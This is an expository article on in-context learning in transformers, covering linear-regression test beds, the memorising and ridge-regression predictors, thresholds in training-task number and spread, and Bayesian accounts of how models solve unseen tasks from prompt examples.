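# Why transformers trained on some tasks can learn unseen tasks from examples in the prompt

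## The question and the terms it needs

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a sequence of items, usually pieces of text called tokens, and predicts what comes next. The network represents each item as a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers revises. Each layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network. In the attention part, each position in the sequence receives information from itself and the positions before it. The network computes a score for each of these positions, uses an operation called softmax to turn the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and mixes the positions' information in those proportions. The feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it does these computations. Training adjusts them in small steps to improve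 predictions on the training data.

In-context learning means solving a task from examples in the prompt, the text a user gives a model after training, without changing the model's weights. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends after "goodbye". The correct continuation is the French word for "goodbye". The ability drew wide attention with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3 and typically put 10 to 100 worked examples in a prompt. Lampinen and colleagues point out that language models also use context to follow instructions, take on roles and extrapolate time series. Most of the theory deals with example pairs, though, because they allow the task to be defined exactly.

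English-to-French translation is all over the internet, so a model that succeeds on that prompt may only be identifying a task it met in training. Transformers sometimes also solve tasks that were absent from training, and it is not obvious why. This is hard to study in a real language model because nobody can list all the tasks in a web-sized collection of text, so researchers turned to problems small enough that they could write down every training task.

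### The linear-regression test bed

The standard problem comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). A prompt is a list of pairs followed by a query, (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_query), where each x is a vector of d numbers and each y a single number. One hidden rule links all the pairs in a prompt:

y = βᵀx + noise

The expression βᵀx is the sum of the products of each entry of x and the matching entry of β. The vector β is the task, and all linear functions of d variables make up the task family. The model has to output the y for x_query. Since β changes from prompt to prompt, the model can only do this by extracting β, or something equivalent, from the pairs.

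*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) defines this formally. A model learns a family in context, up to an error η, if its expected error on the query comes within any chosen margin of η once the prompt is long enough. The definition includes η because some models are too simple to get the answer exactly right.

In the 2022 experiments, every training prompt used a newly drawn β, so the number of tasks was unlimited. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead used a fixed, finite pool of tasks drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, centred on zero). Each training prompt combined one β from the pool with new inputs and new noise. Most of their runs used eight-dimensional inputs, up to 16 examples per prompt, a noise variance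 of 0.25, and a transformer built like GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. The model predicted every y in the sequence from the pairs before it, and the training loss was the squared error averaged over those predictions.

A model trained on a finite pool of tasks can be tested on new prompts that use tasks from the pool, or on prompts that use tasks from outside it. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) calls the error in the first case the memorisation error and the error in the second the generalisation error.

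### What counts as an unseen task

"Unseen" covers at least three situations, and a model can succeed in one and fail in the next.

The mildest case is a fresh draw, where the experimenter takes a new β from the same distribution that supplied the pool. Raventós and colleagues test this by drawing both a limited pool and the test tasks from the same Gaussian. The new β is not in the pool, but if the pool is large, some of its vectors will lie fairly close to the new one.

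A task can also come from a region that training left out. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew training tasks only from a cap on the surface of a sphere, meaning all directions within some angle of a fixed one. They then tested on directions outside the cap. The rule is still linear, but further sampling from the training distribution would never produce the test task. "Task diversity" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean either the number of training tasks or their spread, and experiments can vary these separately. For example, a narrow cap can supply any number of distinct tasks that all resemble one another, while a few dozen Gaussian tasks are spread in every direction.

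The largest step is to a task from another family, as when a model trained on linear functions receives a prompt whose pairs follow a curve. Zhang and colleagues include this case when they analyze what such a model predicts for a new, possibly nonlinear task. Even a perfect method for the training family is not guaranteed to succeed here, because the correct function is outside the set that the method fits.

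Statisticians call a change in the inputs, rather than the task, covariate shift. If the x values at test time are larger than in training, or tend to point in different directions, the model may fail even if the rule β is familiar. Covariate shift matters here mainly as a confounder, because an experimenter who changes tasks and inputs together cannot tell which change caused an error.

### Two predictors and the puzzle

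The linear test bed is useful because one can write down the best possible predictor under each of two assumptions about which tasks can occur.

For squared error the best guess is always the average of the possible answers, each weighted by how probable it is given the prompt. Suppose first that only the T tasks in the pool, β⁽¹⁾ to β⁽ᵀ⁾, can occur, all equally often. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the probability of a task given the prompt falls off exponentially with the squared error that the task makes on the examples. The best estimate of β is then

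memorising estimate = Σₜ wₜβ⁽ᵗ⁾ / Σₜ wₜ, where wₜ = exp( −(1/2σ²) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − β⁽ᵗ⁾ᵀxᵢ)² )

This is a softmax-weighted average over the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues call it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error; a plainer name is "the memorising predictor". That name can mislead slightly, because the predictor stores the list of tasks, not the prompts, and it predicts very well on new prompts as long as a task in the pool generated them. For this reason, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) calls the corresponding solution in a related model "specialised" instead.

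Now suppose instead that any β from the full Gaussian can occur. The same recipe, averaging over what is probable given the prompt, produces a familiar formula:

generalising estimate = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X is the table of example inputs, one per row, y is the column of their answers and I is the identity matrix. The formula is ridge regression, which is an ordinary least-squares fit to the examples in the prompt with an extra term, σ²I, that pulls the estimate towards zero. It does this because large slopes are rare under the Gaussian. If the tasks have variance τ² rather than 1, the extra term becomes (σ²/τ²)I. If there is no noise, the term is zero and the formula becomes ordinary least squares. The formula does not use the list of training tasks.

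Training minimises error on prompts from the pool, and the memorising predictor minimises that error by construction. A perfectly trained transformer would therefore treat every prompt as one of the training tasks, or as a blend of them, and would do badly on anything else. Yet Raventós and colleagues found that once the pool passes a certain finite size, their transformers behave like ridge regression and lose some accuracy on the training tasks. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) calls this "rather paradoxical", which seems fair, because the model gets better at new tasks by falling short of the optimum it was trained to reach.

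The two predictors converge as the pool grows. With enough training tasks, some lie close to any new β, so the weighted average lands near the ridge estimate. In eight or more dimensions, this takes an enormous pool. The puzzle concerns smaller pools, where the two formulas still give clearly different answers and the transformer's answers are closer to the ridge estimate.

### A worked example

With one-dimensional inputs, a task is a slope. Suppose the pool holds two training tasks, with slopes −1 and +1, and the new task has slope 0.5. The prompt contains x = 1, 2 and −1 with the noise-free answers y = 0.5, 1 and −0.5. Both predictors assume a noise variance of 0.25.

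The memorising predictor compares each training slope with the data. Slope +1 misses the three answers by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, giving a sum of squares of 1.5. Slope −1 misses them by 1.5, 3 and 1.5, giving 13.5. Since 1/(2σ²) equals 2, the weights are exp(−3) and exp(−27). The first weight is about 26 billion times the second, so the estimated slope is almost exactly 1.

Ridge regression estimates the weight by dividing the sum of the products xy by the sum of the squares x² plus the noise variance, which gives 3/(6 + 0.25) = 0.48. For the query x = 2, the memorising predictor outputs 2.0 and ridge regression outputs 0.96, while the true value is 1.0.

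More examples do not correct the memorising predictor's error. Its estimate is 0.96 after the first pair, with a little weight left on the wrong-signed slope, and further pairs move it closer to 1.00. The ridge estimate starts at 0.40 and rises slowly towards 0.5. The gap is larger for a new slope of 3, well outside the training range, where the memorising estimate is still 1.00 and ridge gives 2.88.

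On the training tasks the ranking reverses, and the memorising predictor does better. When the true slope is +1 and the prompt has the same inputs, the memorising predictor is right and ridge estimates 0.96. With noise in the answers, the ridge estimate also varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, while the memorising estimate barely changes. So if every training prompt has slope −1 or +1, choosing the nearer of the two is correct, because a prompt that looks like slope 0.5 is a noisy sample of slope +1.

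### Kernel models and feature learning

Explanations of the puzzle differ on what has to change inside the model during training, and these differences correspond to a distinction in the general theory of neural networks.

A kernel model works with features fixed in advance and learns only how to combine them. In the version that Turnbull and Simon use, the input is a whole prompt z, and a fixed function K(z, z′) measures how similar two prompts are. The prediction for a new prompt is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training prompts, and fitting the model means solving one linear system for the weights in that sum. This fit runs across many training prompts, whereas the ridge regression of the generalising predictor runs across the few examples inside one prompt. A neural network can also behave like a kernel model. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) uses "lazy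 training" to describe a model that acts like its own linear approximation around the starting weights. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that in very wide networks, under a standard choice of starting scale, the weights hardly move and the internal representations are essentially frozen, so training amounts to kernel regression. Theorists value kernel models because they can often calculate in advance what the models will learn and from how much data.

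Feature learning is training that changes a network's internal representation of its inputs. Its exact definition is disputed, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum condition that everyone accepts: training must change the activations that a given input produces inside the network. Whether the same network learns features can depend on the scale of its output. In the paper's example, a network of 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When its output is multiplied by 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the three directions that matter. When the output is multiplied by 30, the weights barely change, even though the loss falls. Training with feature learning often needs far less data than training without it, because the network can adapt its representation to the task instead of relying on the one it had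 at the start.

Gu and colleagues compare kernel learning and feature learning in context on one family of nonlinear tasks, in which the output of a linear function is passed through a fixed curve. Their kernel learner passes every input through a fixed nonlinear map and then applies attention. Their feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs and then learns the curve.

### Linear attention and what a forward pass can compute

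Both of those learners use linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. Dropping it makes the model simple enough for exact analysis. With a single layer and the usual simplifications, the prediction for the query is

prediction = (1/N) · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢᵀ W x_query)

where N is the number of examples and W is the one matrix that training adjusts. Each example contributes its answer yᵢ in proportion to how well its input matches the query, with W setting the terms of the match. In this form the prediction is linear in W, so fitting it is itself a linear regression on fixed products of the prompt's entries. The simplicity has a cost. Turnbull and Simon note that linear-attention models of this type cannot express the memorising predictor at all, so they cannot show a model drifting towards it.

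The formula can also carry out one step of gradient descent, the standard method of improving a guess by moving it in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Starting from the guess β = 0, one step on the squared error over the examples in the prompt gives the new guess (η/N) · Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this guess by the query gives the linear-attention formula with W equal to η times the identity. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved this equivalence and found that training single linear-attention layers on regression prompts produced almost exactly this construction.

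In the worked example, the average of the products xy is 1, so a step size of 0.5 recovers the slope of 0.5. But that step size is right only because the average of x² is 2. If all the inputs are doubled and the rule stays the same, the same layer estimates a slope of 2.0, four times too large, while ridge would give 0.49. This is an example of covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues proved that one-layer linear attention tolerates several kinds of shift but not this one, even after training on varied input distributions. In their experiments, larger transformers with softmax tolerated it better.

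Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, did the same for ordinary transformers with softmax and feed-forward parts. They proved that a fixed number of layers can carry out one gradient step on an example, using vectors whose length grows in proportion to d, or update a ridge-regression solution to include one more example, using vectors whose length grows as d². Stacking such blocks gives as many steps as needed. On noise-free problems with eight-dimensional inputs, a trained 16-layer transformer closely matched least squares. When the answers were noisy, the best match was ridge regression with exactly the right amount of shrinkage for the noise level.

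These results showed that a frozen network can run a general method on data it has never seen, which was far from obvious at the time. They do not explain the puzzle, for two reasons. First, a construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Akyürek and colleagues say that their bounds concern what is enough to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. Second, the same architecture can also implement the memorising predictor, since the transformers of Raventós and colleagues matched it when the pool was small. Knowing that the general solution exists therefore doesn't tell us which of the two training will produce.

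The other reason is the training data. Von Oswald and colleagues generated new tasks at every training step in their main experiments, and Akyürek and colleagues drew tasks from the full Gaussian rather than from a fixed pool. Under those conditions ridge regression minimises the training loss, so a model that learns it has done what it was trained to do. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient training of a single linear-attention layer reaches the minimum of its loss, but they also assumed unlimited tasks. For a full transformer trained on a finite pool, a proof that training reaches the minimum would give the wrong prediction, because the minimum is then the predictor that memorises the pool.

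## Experiments in which models solved tasks left out of training

### Linear functions and other function classes

In the main experiments of *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, the researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on noise-free linear functions of 20 variables, using a new function for every prompt. They divided the squared error by 20, so a model that always answers zero scores about 1. With 20 examples, enough for least squares to recover the function exactly, the transformer's error was 0.02. With 40 examples, it fell to 0.0006. The researchers also tried training on a fixed pool of functions, which gave an early sign that transformers trained on some tasks can learn unseen ones from examples in the prompt.

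The transformer could in principle have solved new tasks by finding similar ones among the 32 million task vectors it was trained on, so the researchers estimated the error of a hypothetical predictor that always picks the training vector closest to the true task. Its error was about 0.2, because even 32 million random vectors leave wide gaps in 20 dimensions. The researchers then trained a transformer on only 10,000 vectors, still drawing new inputs for every prompt. The closest vector would now give an error of about 0.5, yet this transformer did almost as well on new tasks as the version trained on unlimited tasks. Even 1,000 vectors were enough for partial success.

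These test tasks were all fresh draws from the training distribution. The researchers also tested task vectors two and three times as long as usual. These are further from the training tasks, since nearly all 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors have a length near 4.5. With 40 examples, the error was 0.0016 for doubled vectors and 0.028 for tripled ones. Doubling and tripling the inputs instead gave errors of 0.043 and 0.58, so the model was much more accurate with unfamiliar tasks than with unfamiliar inputs.

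The same training method worked for linear functions with only three non-zero coefficients, for decision trees and for small neural networks, with a separate transformer trained for each family. On unseen trees, the transformer's error after 100 examples was 0.12. The error of XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program, was 0.62, or 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees use. The transformer trained on small networks could also fit linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. This is only a mild case of transfer to another family, because every linear function is itself a small network of this type. The networks are built from the function max(0, u), and u = max(0, u) − max(0, −u).

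### Scrambled images

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of image-classification tasks used in training. The tasks were made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Within a task, every image is multiplied by the same random matrix, which scrambles the pixels, and the ten labels are shuffled, so a scrambled 3 might be labelled 7. A prompt contains up to 100 images from one task, and the transformer predicts each label from the labelled images before it. An unseen task has a new matrix and a new shuffle.

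The transformers behaved in three ways, depending on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, a model classified even the first image correctly and gained nothing from further examples, presumably because the scrambling alone identified the task. With more tasks, accuracy rose as the model saw more examples, but only on training tasks. With enough tasks (at least 2¹³, or 8,192, in the main experiment), accuracy rose on unseen tasks too. An ordinary network that received one image at a time failed on unseen tasks even when it was made larger, although the added size let it fit proportionally more training tasks.

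Some of the skill carried over to other kinds of images. After 99 labelled examples, a transformer trained only on scrambled digits reached 74% accuracy on digits with new scramblings, 62% on pictures of clothing and 53% on handwritten Japanese characters, where guessing gives 10%. Training a classifier by gradient descent on the same examples gave 70%, 51% and 38%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the transformer reached 19% and gradient descent 15%.

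Kirsch and colleagues also trained a smaller model many times with different random seeds. Almost every run ended either memorising or generalising. At around 6,000 tasks, some runs memorised and others generalised, and with larger numbers of tasks they all generalised. On clothing images the change was more gradual and the split between runs less clean. The training loss could stay almost flat for tens of thousands of steps before dropping sharply. With small batches or very many tasks, a run of 50,000 steps could end before the drop, so adding tasks can hurt if the number of training steps is fixed.

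A fairly simple reading of these results is that the models that generalised had found the better fit to their training data. Their training loss was lower than that of the models that memorised, since a small model struggles to memorise thousands of scramblings. Showing that a model generalises even when another solution would fit the training data better requires knowing the best predictor for the training tasks, and nobody has a formula for that predictor on scrambled digits.

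### The threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues used linear regression because it has a formula for the best possible predictions. Their main model had eight layers and trained on 128 million prompts (500,000 steps of 256 prompts each), whatever the size of the pool of training tasks. For each pool, they measured the transformer's error on training tasks and on new Gaussian tasks, and how far its predictions were from those of the memorising predictor and of ridge regression.

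With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor. With larger pools, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and it did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks.

On its own, this crossover might only mean that training was too short. Every model trained on the same total number of prompts, so a model with 64 tasks got two million prompts per task, while one with 16,384 tasks got fewer than 8,000. Perhaps every model would eventually have memorised its pool of tasks, and those with large pools needed more training to do so.

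To test whether the models were merely undertrained, the researchers held the pool of training tasks fixed and increased the batch from 256 prompts to 512 and then 1,024. If undertraining were the explanation, the extra prompts should have moved all the models towards the memorising predictor. They did so for pools of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks upwards, the extra prompts moved the transformer closer to ridge regression, both on new tasks and on the tasks in the pool. The reversal occurred at the same pool size when the researchers doubled the number of training steps instead of the batch size.

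The threshold in this work is therefore the pool size at which further training stops favouring memorisation, and a model can do well on new tasks with a pool some way below it. This may explain why 10,000 tasks sufficed in the 20-dimensional experiment of *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, even though the threshold here is above 10,000 with only eight dimensions. The earlier model saw about 3,200 prompts per task, and with longer training it might have shifted towards memorising the tasks in its pool.

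A smaller, four-layer model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The threshold didn't change when the researchers trained models of this size for two million steps, four times the usual number. Models trained on fewer tasks than the threshold first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, while those trained on more kept approaching it, with learning curves like those of a model trained on unlimited tasks. This is good evidence against simple undertraining, but it doesn't show what would happen with unlimited training, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence is also limited because the learning rate shrank towards zero during each run.

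They ran several further checks:

- **Tasks between training tasks.** They tested the transformer on directions part-way between pairs of training vectors. With 32 tasks it did no better than the memorising predictor. With 1,024 it did better but fell short of ridge, and with 32,768 it was as good as ridge even at the midpoint.
- **Blurred memories.** A transformer might store the pool imprecisely, and a blurred list of tasks would cover more of the space. To imitate this, the researchers replaced each training task in the memorising predictor with a Gaussian cloud, and tuned its width to give the best results on new tasks. From 8,192 tasks upwards the transformer still did better.
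- **Averaged weights.** They averaged the weights of a small transformer trained on a finite pool with those of one trained on unlimited tasks. From about 8,192 tasks, the average had nearly as low a training loss as the two originals, which suggests that training had led both to the same region of weight space. With smaller pools, the average did much worse.
- **A different task distribution.** When the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, models above the threshold approached the best predictor for that distribution. So the training tasks still shape the general method. They determine which tasks it treats as likely, even when it no longer depends on the individual tasks.

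The threshold also grows slowly as the problem gets harder. It was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in eight dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, about doubling each time the dimension doubled. By contrast, the number of tasks needed for any new task to have a close match in training grows exponentially with the dimension. With about a million tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in all three cases, while the memorising predictor fell further behind as the dimension rose.

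Model size had a less obvious effect. Making the four-layer model deeper or wider raised its threshold, while widening the eight-layer model made no difference. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. Kirsch and colleagues found that only large enough models generalised. The two findings are compatible if a model needs a certain capacity to run a general method, and extra capacity makes a pool easier to memorise. But if lack of capacity were the only obstacle to memorising, widening the eight-layer model should have raised its threshold too.

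Other groups have reproduced the shift at different numbers of training tasks, so the existence of a threshold seems robust even though its value varies. The regression models in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) memorised pools of up to 128 tasks and behaved like ridge regression from 362. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the shift under many training conditions, both in linear regression and in a problem about drawing balls from urns. Related effects occur with modular arithmetic, parity problems and Markov chains. The Markov chain experiments in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used between 8 and 1,024 training tasks.

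### Training on part of a sphere

In all the finite-pool regression experiments described so far, the pool was sampled from the whole task space, so it had gaps but no large region was missing. Goddard and colleagues deliberately left out a region by training only on tasks from a cap on a unit sphere. The cap's size is given by its half-angle, measured from its centre to its edge. A half-angle of 15° gives a small patch, 90° gives half the sphere and 180° gives all of it. In the main experiment, each training prompt used a new task from the cap, so the supply of tasks was unlimited and only their spread varied.

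The inputs had ten dimensions and each prompt held up to 50 examples. The researchers trained twelve ten-layer transformers, one for each cap half-angle from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, for 58,000 steps with 128 prompts per step. They then tested each model on narrow bands of tasks at increasing distances from the centre of the cap, as far as the opposite pole.

Models trained on tasks from caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. When the cap reached about 120°, the error was low and nearly the same at every angle, including the opposite pole, 60° from the nearest training task. Widening the cap to the full sphere brought no further improvement. With noise of variance 0.25 in the answers, the change occurred at about 135°. A second set of runs, with new starting weights and new tasks, showed the same pattern.

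The missing region is smaller than these angles suggest, because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the surface, and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. But Goddard and colleagues also found the change near 120° in the other dimensions they tested, including three, where a 120° cap covers only 75% of the surface, so the models do not need to see nearly all of the sphere. If they needed 94% coverage, the critical angle in three dimensions would be about 152°.

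The transformer's depth made no difference either, as models with two, three and ten layers all changed at about 120°. Unlike this threshold for the spread of tasks, the threshold Raventós and colleagues found for the number of tasks rises with dimension and, for small models, with depth.

### Why a Bayesian predictor cannot leave the cap

A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible task, and updates these probabilities using the examples in the prompt. If the prior is the training distribution, every task outside the cap has a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. The predictor's best estimate is therefore always a weighted average of the tasks in the cap.

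An average of different unit vectors always has a length below one, so the estimate falls inside the sphere unless it is a point in the cap. With many clean examples, nearly all the weight goes to the task in the cap that fits them best.

If the cap has a half-angle of 120° and the true task is at the opposite pole, the nearest task in the cap is 60° away, at a squared distance of 2 − 2cos 60° = 1. Because the inputs have variance one, this is also the expected squared error on a query, and a model that always answered zero would have the same error. Blending tasks from all around the edge of the cap could reduce the error, since their average points towards the pole. But no average of vectors in this cap is closer to the pole than 0.5, so the squared error would still be at least 0.25. In their later experiments, Goddard and colleagues counted a model as successful near the opposite pole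 only if its error was below 0.04.

This makes the result harder to explain than the one with finite pools. With a finite pool, the memorising Bayesian predictor approaches ridge regression as the pool grows, and the transformer does so with far fewer tasks. With a cap, the Bayesian predictor never reaches ridge regression, because tasks on the far side of the sphere keep zero probability however many tasks are drawn from the cap. Blurring the prior would not obviously help, as the blur would have to extend 60° past the cap's edge. Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior, if any, would reproduce their models' behaviour.

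The training loss explains a little of the puzzle. Without noise, least squares recovers any linear rule exactly from ten examples, so knowing that the task lies in the cap improves predictions only before that point. The improvement is large for a narrow cap. Models with caps of up to about 90° beat least squares on short prompts, while models with caps of 120° or more performed much like it. A general method therefore raises the loss only slightly when the cap is wide. This explains why the loss doesn't rule the general method out, but not why training finds it, since a method that worked only inside the cap would have just as low a loss.

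Early in training on a 45° cap, the model's loss followed that of a model given only each input's component along the centre of the cap. All the tasks in such a cap point roughly the same way, so this one component already predicts much of the answer. The model used the other directions only later. With long prompts, the model trained on the narrowest cap, 15°, remained worse than least squares even on tasks from inside the cap.

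Some transfer appeared well before 120°. With training caps of about 45° or wider, the transformers did better near the opposite pole than a Bayesian predictor restricted to the cap, though still badly. They also solved tasks with vectors shorter than one, after training only on vectors of length one. In this second test, the researchers kept the directions within the training cap and changed only the length, so a model can evidently transfer to new lengths while still doing badly on distant directions.

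### Number and spread together

Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models to see how the two kinds of task diversity interact. They combined the twelve cap angles with ten pool sizes, from 4 to 2,048 tasks, and trained four models for each combination. They tested every model on new tasks at the centre of its cap and near the opposite pole, and sorted the results into three groups.

Models trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks both inside the cap and near the opposite pole. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded inside the cap but failed near the opposite pole. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded in both places. The boundary of this last group runs diagonally across the diagram, so the number of tasks needed depends on the cap's angle. Models trained on few tasks from a wide cap did poorly even near its centre, probably because the tasks were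 spread too thinly.

The largest pool in this experiment had 2,048 tasks, well below the threshold of 16,384 to 32,768 in the eight-layer regression experiment. The two figures measure different things, because here a model only had to reach a low error by the end of one fixed training run. Nobody checked whether further training would have shifted it back towards the tasks in its pool.

Goddard and colleagues also looked for the effect outside linear regression. In the first variant, each answer was yes or no, depending on the sign of βᵀx, and the change came at about 135°. In the second, the task was a small neural network with three inputs and 12 weights. When they chose the weights of its two layers from separate spheres, the change again came at about 135°. When they chose all 12 weights from one sphere, the change came at about 60°, and afterwards the errors at different angles were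 close but not identical.

The 60° figure for neural networks is not comparable with the angles for linear functions. The angle between two task vectors measures how different two linear functions are, but it doesn't do this for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights and leaves the function the same. A network far from the cap may therefore compute something close to a function inside it. Using a single sphere also makes some regions easier than others, because near the centre of the cap the second layer's weights are small and the networks resemble one another. The variants still show that a change of this kind can occur in nonlinear problems.

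In a last test, the researchers restricted the inputs to a cap and let the tasks cover the whole sphere. The models again began to handle the missing region once the cap reached about 105°, but the results were much noisier. The researchers suggest this may be because the model receives the inputs directly but has to infer the task.

### What an explanation has to account for

- With enough training tasks, a transformer solves new ones much better than the memorising predictor does, although that predictor has the lower training loss.
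- The number of tasks this takes is finite and grows only about in proportion to the dimension. Below the threshold, further training favours memorisation. Above it, at least for as long as anyone trained these models, further training favours the general method.
- The general method still reflects the distribution of the training tasks, as the Laplace experiment shows.
- Training on a wide enough cap gives accurate predictions for tasks that no average of the training tasks can match. For linear functions without noise, the critical half-angle is about 120°, whatever the dimension or depth.
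- A large number of tasks doesn't make up for a narrow spread, and a wide spread doesn't make up for having only a handful of tasks.

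## The Bayesian account

On the Bayesian account, a model learns from its training data which tasks occur and how often, which gives it a prior over tasks. The examples in the prompt update this prior, narrowing down which task the prompt contains. In-context learning is then a form of recognition. The claim is that the model's outputs match those of a predictor that applies Bayes' rule, though the network itself need not apply the rule step by step.

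### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues developed this view for language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In their example, the prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 correctly predicts "Polish". Ordinary text rarely contains such lists, but it contains many biographies, which tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict biographies well, a model has to infer from the opening words that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues propose that the model makes the same kind of inference from the prompt.

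In their mathematical version, every training document has a hidden concept θ, which comes from a prior p(θ). A hidden Markov model then produces the text: an unseen state changes at random from step to step and emits one token each time, and θ sets the probabilities of the changes. The best continuation of a prompt averages over the concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt) dθ

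The memorising predictor has the same form but uses a list of training tasks instead of concepts. As examples accumulate, p(θ | prompt) concentrates on the concept that fits them. For instance, if each example is typically half as probable under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of about 1,000.

The difficulty is that a prompt doesn't look like a training document. In a biography, "German" is seldom followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between two examples adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds if the examples carry enough information to outweigh the joins. For every concept θ other than the prompt's true concept θ*, they require

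Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Each KL term measures how much worse, on average, θ predicts the j-th token of an example than θ* does. The terms on the right bound the error from starting a new example and from the separator between examples. When the condition holds, the model's most probable answer converges to the correct one as the number of examples grows. When some concepts are too similar to meet the condition, the remaining error still shrinks as the examples get longer, under further conditions.

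The theorem assumes that the model has fitted the training distribution exactly, that the separator doesn't strongly favour any concept, and that every token is possible under θ*. It also assumes that θ* is one of the training concepts and that the prior covers all of them. The theorem therefore explains how a model can handle an unfamiliar prompt format, but its assumptions exclude unfamiliar tasks.

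To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about ten million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Transformers trained on this text became more accurate as the examples in the prompt grew in number and length. Extra examples didn't help transformers trained on only one concept. Learning from examples also failed after training on text with random transitions, even though that text contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. A transformer trained on the five concepts failed on prompts from five new ones. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because models trained on so few tasks also failed in the regression experiments.

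One result fits the Bayesian account less well. A 16-layer transformer predicted held-out text slightly better than an LSTM, an older kind of network without attention (the losses were 1.33 and 1.35), but it scored lower on in-context learning (85% against 96%). A theory that assumes networks fit the training distribution perfectly can't explain such differences between them.

### Predictions for sources drawn afresh

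The account is easier to test when researchers know the prior exactly and draw a new source for every training sequence. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, did this with coins and Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it. They calculated how a Bayesian predictor with the training prior would behave, then measured how the transformer behaved.

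One transformer trained on coins whose probability of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another trained on coins with any probability from 0 to 1. On new coins with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, using the correct narrow prior instead of the broad one should reduce the total loss over 256 predictions by 2.290 bits. The first transformer's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's.

Feder and Urbanke's most relevant test used sequences from outside the transformer's training family. Each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values, and in training the two values followed independent chains. At test time, the researchers shuffled the symbols, so the two values were no longer independent. A Bayesian predictor that assumes independent chains cannot learn the new pattern, however long the sequence. In one condition, its theoretical permanent extra loss was 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols,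 the measured extra loss was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 bits for the transformer.

This strongly supports the account, because a prior fixed in advance predicted a failure as well as a success. But the transformers needed enough capacity. When the pairing of values with symbols was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer models did slightly worse than a predictor that ignored the pairs, while eight-layer models with more training came close to the Bayesian predictor. Feder and Urbanke's setting also avoids the finite-pool puzzle, since every sequence has a new source.

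### The zero-prior objection

The reason that a Bayesian predictor cannot leave the spherical cap applies to any prior that rules tasks out. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a task after the model has seen the prompt:

P(task | prompt) = P(prompt | task) · P(task) / P(prompt)

If P(task) is zero, the result is zero for every possible prompt. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, point out that this holds however many examples the prompt contains. (Their own way round the problem is to break a new task into familiar steps.)

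For linear regression, the objection needs slightly more careful wording, because any exact β also has probability zero under a Gaussian prior, yet ridge regression can still learn it. Learning β requires a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of β, however small. A Gaussian prior does this, but a finite pool doesn't, since almost every new β has a neighbourhood that contains no training task.

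A predictor that gives the true task no probability can still be right by luck. In the earlier example, weights of one quarter on the training slope of −1 and three quarters on +1 would produce the true slope of 0.5, but further examples would move the estimate towards 1.

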